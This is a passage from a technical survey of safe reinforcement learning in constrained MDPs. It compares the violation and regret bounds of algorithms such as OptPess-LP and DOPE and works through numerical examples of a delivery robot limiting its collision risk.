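In 2024, Müller and colleagues answered the open question with the first primal-dual algorithm whose positive violation provably grows more slowly than K. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, but not that a safe policy is known in advance, and they make three main changes.

They add a reward for randomness, equal to a small weight μ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Without this reward, the best policy switches abruptly from the shortcut to the detour as the penalty passes 80. The reward makes the switch gradual, so at some penalty slightly above 80 the best policy takes the shortcut 20 percent of the time.

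They also pull the price back towards zero in every step:

λ ← (1 − ημ)λ + η[V̂_c(π_k) − τ].

This damps the oscillations, but once the price λ stops changing, expected danger exceeds the limit by μλ. With a price near 80, keeping that excess below 0.001 requires a weight μ of about 0.00001. The weight therefore has to be smaller the longer the learner will run, but a smaller weight damps the oscillations more slowly.

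The third change lets the Lagrange multipliers, which weight the constraints, range over a wider interval than usual. The proof needs this to handle several constraints at once. Müller and colleagues then show that the policy and the multipliers together approach the solution of the modified problem, so the latest policy improves, not just the average over policies.

The resulting bound on positive violation, and on regret without cancellation, is of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93. The bound on average violation per episode therefore shrinks like K^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a √K bound.

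Müller and colleagues interpret their theorem as guaranteeing approximate safety in most episodes. Every episode that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the total positive violation. If that total is at most B, there can be at most B/ε such episodes, and their share goes to zero when B grows more slowly than the number of episodes K. A bound on signed violation doesn't limit the number of these episodes. Setting the limit slightly lower during learning strengthens the theorem's guarantee to strict safety in most episodes.

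The bound can take a very long time to guarantee that most episodes are free of violations, though. If we ignore constants and set ε to 0.1, it allows violations in half of all episodes until K exceeds 20¹⁴, which is more than 10¹⁸. The theorem proves that such an algorithm can exist, but the rate is too slow to give an operator much assurance.

The simulations are more encouraging. Müller and colleagues generated a small CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating and breaking the limit, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the oscillations but not their size. The damped version settled, although the standard algorithm did better on the signed measure. Müller and colleagues chose the settings for these runs by experiment, because those from the theorem would have needed many more episodes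 to show a benefit.

### How far have the rates improved?

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached √K a few months later without solving linear programmes. Their penalty weight is zero if the current policy appears to meet the limit and a fixed high value if it does not. The high value is large enough that, apart from estimation errors, no policy can score better than the best permitted one. No episode can then score above that level and offset a bad one. To set the high value, however, the algorithm needs to know the largest margin by which any policy stays below the limit.

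Zuo and colleagues instead make the learner aim below the limit, by a margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6) in episode t. The errors from learning shrink at least as fast, so positive violation grows at most logarithmically. The drawback is a regret of order K^(5/6).

The constant can be enormous, because it includes an initial phase in which the proof allows any amount of violation. The length of that phase grows with at least the ninth power of H, which is about two million when H is 5. In simulations with 5 steps, the method kept violation close to zero, but Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious. The experiments therefore support the general design more than the margin in the theorem.

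Other work removes the need for strict feasibility. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, obtain √K bounds on regret and violation without strict feasibility when costs come from a fixed distribution, and add guarantees on positive violation. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, let the constraint change arbitrarily between episodes, provided that some policy satisfies every version of it. They also allow very large state spaces by assuming that transitions, rewards and costs are linear functions of known features. The learner sees the full cost function after each episode, which is more information than a robot usually gets.

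| Algorithm | Positive violation | Regret | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programmes | √K | √K | Some policy is feasible |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | Some policy is strictly feasible |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | √K | √K | Strict feasibility, with the largest slack known |
| Zuo and colleagues | Nearly constant | K^(5/6) | Some policy is strictly feasible |
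| Yu and colleagues | √K | √K, with cancellation | Linear structure, costs revealed after each episode |

Guarantees for the latest policy have also improved. Müller and colleagues show that, when the model is known, on the order of ε^(−10) updates are enough to come within ε of the optimum. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many updates. Lu and colleagues reduce the rate to ε^(−3.5), or about 11 times as many updates, for a method that starts from a good initial policy. Their result assumes a known environment and does not bound violations during exploration.

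A bound may also leave out some of the policies that the learner runs. Zhou and colleagues study a learner that takes random exploratory actions to discover useful features of the environment. The policies that their algorithm returns have a positive violation of order √K. For the policies that include the exploratory actions, the best bound is K^(7/8), and it requires less exploration than the √K result. This second bound matters for safety during learning because a robot can collide while exploring. Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode.

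### A hundred accidents within the limit

Zero violation does cover each episode, but it is a promise about probabilities. Suppose the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.01 per episode, and every policy in a run of 10,000 episodes meets it. The expected number of collisions may still be as high as

10,000 × 0.01 = 100.

If the robot uses the whole limit in every episode, it will have about 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes, typically give or take about 10. The probability of at least one collision is 63 percent after the first 100 episodes, and a collision is practically certain after 10,000. The robot with the oscillating penalty would also have about 100 collisions in that time. Zero violation spreads the danger evenly over the episodes but does not reduce the total below what the limit permits.

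An operator who wants at most a 1 percent chance of any collision in 10,000 episodes needs to set τ, the limit per episode, to about one in a million. Lowering δ does not help, because it only makes the learner less likely to misjudge a policy, and a correctly judged policy may still end in an accident as often as τ allows.

The operator also cannot tell from a few episodes whether the learner is staying within the limit. A collision may happen under a policy that meets the limit, and a robot that always takes the shortcut, which carries five times the permitted danger, still has a 60 percent chance of completing ten deliveries without a collision.

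## Why must the learner already know a safe policy?

The zero-violation requirement applies from the first episode, before the learner has any data, so the learner can rely only on prior knowledge to choose a safe first policy.

### Two worlds that look the same

A new robot is at a junction with a left and a right route. In one possible world, the left route ends in a collision half the time and the right route never does. In the other world, the routes are swapped. The limit on the collision probability is 0.05. If the robot goes left with probability q, its expected danger is 0.5q in the first world and 0.5(1 − q) in the second. These sum to 0.5 for any q, so the expected danger in at least one of the worlds is at least 0.25, which is five times the limit.

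Choosing q itself at random does not help. No value of q is safe in both worlds, so the chance of picking a value safe in the first and the chance of picking one safe in the second add up to at most 1. So in at least one world, the robot's first policy breaks the limit with probability at least one half. A better learning algorithm cannot change this, because the robot has not yet observed anything to learn from.

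Strict feasibility holds in both worlds because each contains a perfectly safe route, but the robot still does not know which way to go. It needs to know a safe policy, meaning one that is safe in every world it considers possible, though nobody needs to have tested it. If the limit were 0.25, for example, the robot could toss a fair coin at the junction to choose a route and stay within the limit in either world.

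The formal results mostly concern bandits, the simplest decision problems. A bandit is an MDP with one state and episodes of one step, so a policy is a choice, possibly random, among actions (also called arms). According to Stradi and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, no learner can both keep every round within the limit with high probability and have a regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds even in simple bandits where each arm's rewards and costs come from a fixed distribution.

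To guarantee zero violation, the learner must already know a strictly feasible policy. Stradi and colleagues think that real applications usually have one, a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. That is plausible for a delivery robot parked at its depot, but less so for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

### A safe action that teaches nothing

Sridharan and Yoo (2024) show in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* that a learner that knows one safe action may still be stuck. In their model, the learner must choose a safe action in every round, and it gets a noisy measurement of how far that action's danger is above or below the limit. The learner does not know the function that determines an action's danger, but knows a class of functions that contains it, such as all linear functions.

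In their example, actions are vectors and the danger of action a is the product f·a, which must not exceed 0. The learner does not know f, and the only action it knows to be safe is the zero vector, whose danger is 0 for every f. Measuring that danger reveals nothing about f, so the learner must keep choosing the zero vector forever.

Sridharan and Yoo turn this into a general condition. Take a set of safe actions that includes all those the learner knows to be safe at the start. Suppose that even if the learner knew exactly how dangerous every action in the set was, each action outside it might still be unsafe. Suppose also that the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by some amount g. Then any learner that guarantees safety in every round loses at least g per round, so its regret after T rounds is at least gT. To prove this, suppose the learner is told at the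 start that the whole set is safe, which only adds to its knowledge. It still cannot choose anything outside the set, because it cannot rule out that the action is unsafe.

A robot on the footpath may be in this position. Suppose crossing the yard ends in a collision with probability 0.005 and the limit is 0.01, so crossing is permitted. If the robot can learn nothing about the yard from the footpath, it can never establish that crossing is permitted, and it keeps earning 6 per delivery when it could earn 9.95.

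The paper's main impossibility theorem uses a measure of how well the learner can escape such traps. In each round, the learner must replace an action it would like to take, but cannot yet prove safe, with a safe one. The measure is the loss from this replacement minus a multiple of the uncertainty about the safe action's danger, which represents what the learner can find out by taking that action. If the average of this measure stays above zero in the long run for every way of choosing replacements, safe learning is impossible.

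The theorem assumes that losses are the same in every round, that outside circumstances do not change between rounds, and that unsafe actions are exactly as rewarding as the best safe one. It also requires a class of danger functions that is not too complex, and it holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. For expectation constraints, the most important assumption is that every action must be safe, which is stricter than a limit on average danger.

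### What slack buys

Under an expectation constraint, the robot may try out an unknown policy now and then. Let c0 be the expected danger of its known safe policy. Before each episode, the robot tosses a biased coin. With probability λ it runs the unknown policy for the whole episode, and otherwise it runs the safe one. If the unknown policy has expected danger d, the combination has expected danger

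λd + (1 − λ)c0.

The robot does not know d. But if the danger of an episode is at most 1, as it is when only the first collision counts, then d is at most 1 too. The constraint is therefore certain to hold if λ + (1 − λ)c0 ≤ τ, which means

λ ≤ (τ − c0)/(1 − c0).

With a limit of τ = 0.05 and a safe policy with c0 = 0.01, this gives 0.04/0.99, or about 0.04. The robot may run a policy it knows nothing about in one episode out of 25.

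The numerator, τ − c0, is the slack. If c0 equals τ, the safe policy is already at the limit and λ has to be zero, since any chance of running a policy that always collides would push the average over. The learner therefore needs a safe policy with c0 below τ, except when the safe policy itself varies its actions. For example, a robot that goes through the yard on a quarter of its deliveries, which puts it exactly at the limit, can learn from its own data that the yard is the dangerous part. It can then create slack by going there less often.

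The largest possible danger matters as much as the slack. If the robot counts every step in a forklift lane and an episode has 50 steps, the worst case is 50 instead of 1. With the same limit and the same safe policy, λ falls to 0.04/49.99, or about one episode in 1,250.

Stradi and colleagues use this rule for the learner's first episode, and so does *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). With several constraints, the strictest one determines λ. In later episodes, the learner can replace the worst-case value of d with an upper estimate from its data. For example, once it can show that d is at most 0.2, the permitted share of trial episodes rises from 4 to 21 percent.

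The learner can measure c0 by running the safe policy repeatedly, so it does not have to know c0 in advance. Li and colleagues let it continue until the measured slack is clearly larger than the statistical error. It then uses a cautious estimate that, with high probability, leaves it at least half of the true slack. The measurement episodes are all safe, but there may be many. For a true slack of 0.04, a million planned episodes and 95 percent confidence, their bound on the length of this phase is about 91,000 episodes.

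### One patient in 25

The mixing rule keeps the average within the limit but does not restrict the trial episodes, in which the robot may run a policy that is certain to collide. Over 10,000 episodes with λ = 0.04, the robot could run such a policy about 400 times and collide each time. The safe policy would add about 96 collisions, for a total of about 496, just below the 500 that the limit allows.

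The robot also has to toss the coin afresh before every episode. If it instead ran the safe policy for 24 episodes and the unknown one in every 25th, the expected number of collisions would be the same, but every 25th policy could exceed the limit by 0.95, so the robot would fail the test of zero violation. It passes with the coin because the theorem applies to the combined policy before the toss. The two schemes are equally dangerous for someone who crosses the yard on a random day. Under either scheme, someone who knew when the unknown policy was running would stay away.

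Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study both kinds of limit. In their bandits, a vector of features describes each action, and the expected reward and cost are linear in these features with unknown coefficients. In the first setting, every action the learner chooses must have an expected cost of at most τ. In the second, only the average of this expected cost over the learner's random choice of action must be at most τ. (They call the first setting "high probability" and the second "in expectation", but the guarantees in both hold with high probability.) Because the limit applies from the first round, both settings require an action whose expected cost is known to be strictly below τ. A company could use its current strategy, whose cost it has already measured.

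The first setting has no solution for ordinary bandits with separate arms. Pacchiano and colleagues explain that this is because pulling the safe arm gives no information about the others, and pulling another arm to learn about it may itself break the limit. In the second setting, the learner can pull the unknown arms with a small probability, as in the mixing rule.

The first setting becomes solvable under the assumption that the learner can choose any action on the straight line between the safe action and each of the others. For example, suppose the established dose of a drug causes a serious side effect in 1 percent of patients, the limit is 5 percent, and a much higher dose might cause the side effect in everyone who takes it. If the limit applies to the average, a doctor may give one patient in 25 the full untested dose. If the limit applies to every choice and the risk grows linearly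 with the dose, the doctor may instead raise everyone's dose by 4 percent of the distance to the new one. The same calculation gives an average risk of at most 4.96 percent in both cases, but in the second no patient faces a higher risk than any other. The second approach depends on the risk growing linearly, which the doctor cannot check without giving somebody a higher dose.

Pacchiano and colleagues still see good reasons to relax the limit, since applying it to every action often makes the learner too cautious. In the shortcut example, relaxing it raises the robot's return by 0.8 per delivery. Whether this gain is worthwhile depends on whether the danger falls on parcels, which the operator can average over, or on particular people.

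### When the safe policy exists but nobody knows it

The two-worlds argument rules out zero violation for a learner that knows only that a strictly safe policy exists. Such a learner can still keep its violation small. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, and another, OptPess-LP, for learners that do know a safe policy.

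OptPess-PrimalDual does not require a safe policy as input, but it does require c0, the expected danger of some strictly safe policy. An operator might know c0 without having the policy. For example, accident records could show that human couriers collide on one delivery in 200, even though nobody can write down how they steer in a form a robot could use.

Like the primal-dual methods of the previous section, the algorithm puts a price on danger. It estimates costs optimistically, so without a correction it would enforce the limit too weakly. Liu and colleagues therefore make it aim below the limit by a margin ε_k, which shrinks roughly like 1/√k over the episodes. After episode k, the update is

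λ ← max(0, λ + V̂_c(π_k) + ε_k − τ),

where λ is now the running total from which the algorithm computes the price and V̂_c is the estimated danger. To get the price, it divides λ by (τ − c0)H√k, and this is where it uses c0.

The proof that violation stays bounded is mostly bookkeeping. In each episode, λ grows by at least V̂_c(π_k) + ε_k − τ. Adding this up over all K episodes gives

[V̂_c(π₁) − τ] + … + [V̂_c(π_K) − τ] ≤ λ_{K+1} − (ε₁ + … + ε_K).

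The true danger differs from the estimates by a total of order √K, ignoring logarithmic factors, and λ_{K+1} is also at most of order √K. The margins add up to order √K too, and Liu and colleagues chose them large enough to cancel the other two terms, leaving a remainder that does not depend on K.

The proof bounds the total signed violation, with negative totals set to zero. A learner can meet such a bound and never stop exceeding the limit, as the alternating robot in the previous section does.

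The constant can also be very large. For 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps, a slack of 1 and 95 percent confidence, the formula for ε_k keeps the margin above half the slack for about 1.4 billion episodes. During those episodes, the proof does not rely on the tightened problem having a solution, and the bound allows for the largest possible violation each time. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not show that it will.

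### Why counting every step changes the answer

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, prove a lower bound that seems to contradict this result. In their model, every state s has an unknown cost c(s), and a state is unsafe if its cost exceeds τ. Each visit to an unsafe state adds c(s) − τ to the agent's violation, and visits to safe states leave it unchanged. A policy is feasible if it has no chance of reaching an unsafe state.

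Any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 in every environment has an expected violation of at least order √(ST) in some environment, where S is the number of states and T is the total number of steps. The regret condition excludes learners that stay safe by never exploring.

A rough calculation shows where √(ST) comes from. Suppose the agent measures costs with noise of size 1. If a state's cost exceeds the limit by g, the agent needs about 1/g² visits to notice. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so the violation reaches about 1/g before the agent notices. That is 10 for a state that exceeds the limit by 0.1, and 100 for one that exceeds it by 0.01. Mildly unsafe states add the most violation because the agent takes so long to recognise them. If T steps are spread evenly over S states, each state gets T/S visits, which is just enough to detect an excess of about √(S/T).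 The violation is then about √(T/S) per state, or √(ST) across all S states.

This does not contradict the constant bound of Liu and colleagues, partly because signed violation lets cautious episodes cancel dangerous ones. But Stradi and colleagues have a constant bound even for positive violation, which does not allow this cancelling. The other reason is that an expectation constraint averages within each episode. If the agent suspects that a state is slightly too dangerous, it can visit that state rarely and spend the rest of the episode in safer ones, which leaves slack to absorb the error in its estimate. In the model of Xiong and colleagues, every visit to an unsafe state counts in full, no matter how rare such visits are or how safe the rest of the episode is.

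The lower bound also relies on environments that get harder as T grows, because the excess that causes the most total violation gets smaller. If every unsafe state instead exceeds the limit by at least a fixed gap, the algorithm of Xiong and colleagues has a violation that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. One part of its bound, S divided by the gap, comes from recognising the unsafe states. The other, S²AH² with A actions, comes from transitions the agent has not seen before. The agent learns that an action can lead to a certain state only when it sees this happen. It can make at most S²AH such discoveries, and each may involve violations in up to H steps.

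Their simulations show that the two requirements lead to different behaviour. The algorithms for expectation constraints, including one by Liu and colleagues, settled on policies with low expected violation. The step-wise algorithm approached the best return possible without entering unsafe states.

### Confining the violation to a first phase

The 2026 paper by Li and colleagues removes the need to know c0 and limits violation to an initial phase. It assumes only that some strictly safe policy exists. It covers learners that balance several rewards, such as speed and energy use.

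In the first phase, the learner ignores rewards and practises being safe. One algorithm chooses policies that reduce danger. If there are several constraints, a second algorithm gives more weight to whichever has the least room. The learner adds up how far its observed danger has been below the limit, and stops when the total is too large to be due to luck and learning errors. The threshold for this grows like √t after t episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. A steady margin adds up in proportion to t, so the total eventually passes the threshold.

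The learner then builds a safe policy from its own history by choosing at random, before each episode, one of the policies it has run so far. The expected danger of this mixture is the average of theirs, which the learner now knows to be below the limit. The mixture's estimated slack is at least half the largest slack that any policy has. The learner can then apply the mixing rule as if it had been given the safe policy. With high probability, every later policy meets the limit, and total positive violation is at most the length of the first phase times the largest possible danger of an episode.

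Stradi and colleagues had already used such a phase for learners with a single reward. Their bound on its length grows as 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy, while the newer bound grows as 1/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and ρ = 1, the newer bound is about 78,000 episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. For ρ = 0.1, it is a hundred times as large. One version of the algorithm also collects enough data to plan for any later weighting of the rewards, so an operator can change priorities without having the robot repeat the risky exploration.

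Li and colleagues also cover what they call stepwise constraints, but they mean limits on the expected cost at a given time step. Averaging still works under such limits, so the √(ST) lower bound does not apply.

An operator can manage danger more easily when it is confined to a first phase than when the same amount is spread over the whole run. The learner can tell from its own data when the phase is over, so the robot could spend it on a closed site with nobody around. But the theorem assumes that the environment stays the same throughout. If the forklifts in the real yard move differently from those on the test site, the policy the robot brings with it may not be safe there, and the learner faces the same problem as at the junction with two possible worlds.

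## How do algorithms keep every episode within the limit?

The mixing rule lets a learner run an untested policy in a small random share of episodes, and it allows for the most danger that policy could pose. Most policies are far less dangerous than that, and an algorithm can admit more of them as it collects data while keeping each one within the limit.

Algorithms with zero violation usually stay within the limit by being optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about danger. They assume the highest rewards that are plausible given the data, which gives the agent a reason to try unfamiliar actions. They also assume the greatest plausible danger, and let the agent try these actions only as often as the limit would allow if that assumption were true. The planner of Efroni and colleagues was optimistic about danger too, so its robot kept taking the shortcut until it had collided dozens of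 times.

In the first yard example, the collision probability is 0.04 and the limit is 0.01, so the best permitted policy goes through the yard on 25 percent of deliveries. A pessimistic robot starts by assuming that every trip through the yard ends in a collision, so it goes there on 1 percent of deliveries. Suppose 4 percent of these trips end in a collision. After 100 trips, the upper end of the 95 percent Hoeffding interval is 0.176, so the robot may use the yard on 0.01/0.176, or about 6 percent, of deliveries. After 10,000 trips, the upper end is 0.054 and the share is 19 percent. With more trips, the share approaches 25 percent, but it cannot exceed that as long as the interval contains the true collision probability.

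### OptPess-LP, step by step

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, extends this idea to tasks with many states and steps. The agent knows a safe policy π₀ and its expected danger c0, but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the danger of an H-step episode is at most H. The task has S states and A actions, and the algorithm does the following before each of the K episodes.

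1. It estimates every transition probability, reward and cost by the average of what the agent has seen so far. It keeps separate counts for each step of the episode, because the environment may behave differently at different steps.
2. It computes a margin of error for each state and action, β = √(Z/N). Here N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step (or 1 if it never has), and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). It then raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β and each estimated reward by αβ, where α is a larger number explained below.
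3. It calculates the expected danger of π₀ from the estimated transitions and the raised costs. If this pessimistic danger is (τ + c0)/2 or more, the agent runs π₀ for the episode.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic danger is at most τ, and the agent runs the one with the highest optimistic return. Finding it takes a linear programme over occupancy measures.

The threshold in the third step is halfway between c0 and the limit τ. Once the pessimistic danger of π₀ falls below it, at least half the slack is left for other policies. If the threshold were τ, the algorithm might start planning when π₀ was almost the only policy that passed the test.

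### Why every policy it runs is safe

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the margins of error are correct in all K episodes. The rest of the proof assumes that they are.

A policy's pessimistic danger can differ from its true danger for two reasons. One is that the costs are different. The estimated cost is at most β too low and the algorithm raises it by (1 + HS)β, so the raised cost exceeds the true cost by at least HSβ. The other is that the estimated transitions may lead the agent to the wrong states. Each of the S next-state probabilities is wrong by at most β, and arriving in the wrong state changes the later danger by at most H. The transition error can therefore hide at most HSβ of danger. Adding the two effects for each step gives

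pessimistic danger − true danger ≥ HSβ − HSβ = 0.

So any policy whose pessimistic danger is at most τ also has a true expected danger of at most τ. This holds for all policies at once, as it must, because the planner searches for the policy that seems best and so tends to find policies whose data made them look good by chance. A confidence interval for one policy, fixed in advance, would not protect against this selection.

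The learner already knew that π₀ was safe, so the agent can run it without relying on the estimates, even though the pessimistic danger of π₀ may be hundreds of times the limit at first. The learner can also use a cautious estimate of c0, measured as in the previous section, instead of the exact value. This at most doubles the main term of the regret bound.

### Why the reward estimates must be inflated

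In ordinary optimistic learning, the best policy is always among the candidates, and its estimated value is at least its true value. The planner chooses the policy with the highest estimate, so that estimate is also at least the best policy's true value. If the chosen policy then does worse than the best policy would, its estimate was too high somewhere, and running it supplies the missing data.

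This argument fails when the planner is pessimistic about danger. The best permitted policy's expected danger is often at the limit, so a pessimistic estimate puts it above the limit and the planner has to exclude that policy. The planner could then settle on a cautious policy it already has good estimates for, and never collect the data it needs to allow the best one.

Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the best policy has a true danger of 0.05 but a pessimistic danger of 0.09. The pessimistic danger of π₀ is 0.03. A mixture that runs the best policy with probability γ and π₀ otherwise passes the test if

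0.09γ + 0.03(1 − γ) ≤ 0.05,

so γ can be at most a third. The mixture is sure of only a third of the best policy's return, since π₀ may earn nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore inflate the rewards until the best policy looks at least three times as good as it is, which makes the mixture look at least as good as the best policy really is. The planner's choice looks at least as good as the mixture, and the usual argument works again. (The mixture appears only in the proof. The agent never has to compute it, and could not, since it does not know the best policy.)

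The multiplier that always achieves this is

α = 1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/(τ − c0).

The last term grows as the slack shrinks, because a smaller slack leaves room for less of the best policy in the mixture.

### The theorem, and how long the first phase can last

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that OptPess-LP runs has expected danger at most τ, and its regret is at most of order

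H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c0) + H⁵S³A/min(τ − c0, (τ − c0)²),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term grows like √K. The second covers, among other things, the episodes in which the agent has to run π₀.

The proof bounds the number of such episodes by adding up overestimates. As long as the agent is running π₀ under the rule in the third step, the pessimistic danger of π₀ exceeds its true danger by at least half the slack. But each overestimate shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n such episodes, so their total grows only like √n. If that total is at most B√n, then

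n(τ − c0)/2 ≤ B√n, and so n ≤ 4B²/(τ − c0)².

The number is finite and hardly depends on K, but it can be extremely large. Take a small task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, a limit of 0.05, c0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. Suppose that π₀ always follows the same path, which is the most favourable case, because every episode adds one observation to each of the ten estimates that matter. Suppose also that the estimated costs along the path are exactly right. The algorithm raises each of them by (1 + 10 × 10)β = 101β, so over ten steps the pessimistic danger of π₀ is 0.01 + 1010β. It has to fall below the threshold of 0.03:

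0.01 + 1010 × √(Z/N) < 0.03.

For K around 10¹¹, Z = ln(6.4 × 10⁶ × K) is about 41. Solving for N gives

N > (1010/0.02)² × 41 ≈ 10¹¹.

At one episode a minute, a hundred billion episodes take about 200,000 years. The agent is safe throughout, but it only repeats the policy it started with.

This figure comes from the constants in the published algorithm, which Liu and colleagues chose to make the proof work. It is not a lower bound on what safe learning requires. Nearly all of it comes from the allowance for transition errors. Without that allowance, the factor 101 would be 1 and about ten million episodes would be enough. The allowance covers the case where all ten next-state probabilities are wrong by the full margin, each in the direction that understates the danger most, and a wrong turn could add the full 10 units.

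By the bound of Li and colleagues in the previous section, measuring the slack of a safe policy such as π₀ takes about 91,000 episodes when the slack is 0.04. OptPess-LP has to wait much longer because it calculates a policy's danger from separate estimates for each state and action, and the errors in those estimates add up. It needs the separate estimates to evaluate policies the agent has never run.

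Progress is slow even after the first phase. The margin β for an action that the agent has never tried is √41, or about 6.4, so the algorithm assigns the action about 650 units of danger, although no episode can contain more than 10. With 0.02 of the limit unused, the agent may try such an action in only about one episode in 32,000. Capping the assigned danger at 10 would allow one episode in 500, and the proof would still hold.

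The optimism is just as extreme. Here α is about 101,000, a thousand times the multiplier for danger. By the end of the first phase, the agent has followed the same path a hundred billion times. The algorithm still adds about 2, twice the largest possible reward for a step, to the reward of every step on that path.

### A second dose of optimism

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) designed DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) to fix this excess of caution. It keeps OptPess-LP's raised costs and inflated rewards. But OptPess-LP plans with the average transition estimates, while DOPE lets the planner choose favourable transition probabilities within their confidence intervals, as the main algorithm of Efroni and colleagues does. If the data don't settle whether an unexplored corridor leads to the customer's door, the planner may assume that it does.

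Like the optimistic planner that broke the limit, this planner can choose a world in which its policy is less dangerous than in the real one, so the raised costs have to cover the difference. They include a penalty at each state and action, equal to H times the total width of the transition intervals there. The safety proof shows that moving from the chosen world to the real one cannot add more danger than this penalty. The published proof assumes that the real and chosen probabilities differ by at most one interval half-width, but they can differ by two, because each can be a half-width from the average estimate on opposite sides. Doubling the penalty fixes this and changes only the constants.

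DOPE also uses narrower intervals. Their half-width for a transition probability with estimate p̂ is

√(4p̂(1 − p̂)L/N) + 14L/(3N),

where L is a logarithmic term like Z. The first part is small when p̂ is close to 0 or 1, as it is for most next states in most tasks, and the second part shrinks like 1/N instead of 1/√N. OptPess-LP uses the same width for every probability. In the ten-state example, where π₀ always follows the same path, the first part vanishes altogether. DOPE's planning problem is then sure to have a solution after about 20 million episodes, roughly 5,000 times sooner than with OptPess-LP.

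DOPE first runs the safe policy for a preset number of episodes, on the order of S²AH⁴/(τ − c0)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Its regret is then at most of order SH³√(AK)/(τ − c0), which is a factor of √S below the bound for OptPess-LP. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, all its policies meet the limit. DOPE still needs to know a safe policy and that policy's expected danger. Its planning problem is also larger, as it was for Efroni and colleagues.

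### What happened in the simulations

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms in three small simulated tasks and averaged 20 runs of each.

- In the first, three states form a circle and the agent either moves on or stays put. Staying counts as one unit of constraint cost, with an average of at most 3 allowed in an episode of 6 steps.
- The second concerns video streaming from a wireless base station. The fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step and the slow one with probability 0.1. The agent tries to keep a buffer of up to 20 packets from running empty, and may use the fast service on average for at most 5 of 10 steps.
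- In the third, a shop orders stock each day for a week, with room for 6 items, and tries to maximise revenue within a limit on its expected costs.

The safe policy for each task came from solving the true problem with the limit set to 10 or 20 percent of its real value. DOPE and OptPess-LP both started from that policy.

DOPE stayed within the limit in every episode. Its regret grew linearly while it was running the safe policy, then followed the expected √K curve. The optimistic algorithm of Efroni and colleagues had less regret but exceeded the limit. OptPess-LP never exceeded it, but kept using the safe policy for very long stretches, and its regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had levelled off. Bura and colleagues, who were the first to implement OptPess-LP, say it is so pessimistic that it discourages exploration. Starting DOPE from a less cautious safe policy lowered its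 regret slightly.

The published formulas predict OptPess-LP's poor performance. In the three-state task, with a million planned episodes and δ = 0.01, a safe policy that always followed one path would need roughly 200,000 episodes to pass the threshold with OptPess-LP's intervals, but only about 8,000 with DOPE's. Bura and colleagues credit the improvement to DOPE's added optimism about the model, but DOPE also has narrower intervals, and the simulations do not test the two changes separately. My calculation does not depend on optimism about the model, so the narrower intervals probably explain much of the difference.

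The tasks also had loose limits on things like the use of a fast connection. The slack was 80 or 90 percent of a limit of several units, whereas an operator who accepts one collision in 20 deliveries has a slack of at most 0.05. The length of the first phase grows with the inverse square of the slack, so these results are weak evidence of how soon DOPE would begin to explore under a limit on rare accidents.

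A later algorithm, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps the double optimism and makes both corrections smaller. Its regret bound is of order S√(AH⁵K)/(τ − c0), lower than DOPE's by a factor of √H, according to the comparison in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

### Getting the safe policy from a known model of the danger

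AlwaysSafe, an algorithm that Simão, Jansen and Spaan published in 2021, can work out a safe policy from an abstract model of the environment, so the designer doesn't have to supply the policy. As Bura and colleagues describe it, the designer must instead separate the features of the environment that matter for safety from the rest, and supply a simplified model built from them. For the delivery robot, this model might contain its position and the movements of the forklifts but leave out the value of the parcels and the customers' habits.

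AlwaysSafe then plans with optimistic transitions, like the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, and tightens the limit using a rule of thumb. It assumes a known model of the danger instead of a given safe policy. This works well where engineers understand the hazards better than the task, but it does not help a robot that has yet to learn how often crossing the yard ends in a collision.

AlwaysSafe has no proven bound on regret. Of the three tasks, only the three-state task has the structure it requires. Both of its variants stayed within the limit there, but their regret did not settle into √K growth during the run. The original evaluation of AlwaysSafe compared the expected costs of its policies with the optimum. Bura and colleagues object that small differences can add up to regret that grows linearly, because a learner that stays slightly below the optimum loses a little in every episode.

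### Too many states to count

All these algorithms keep separate counts for every state and action. That doesn't work for a robot with a camera, because even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. The robot will hardly ever see the same image twice, so it has to apply what it learns in one state to others.

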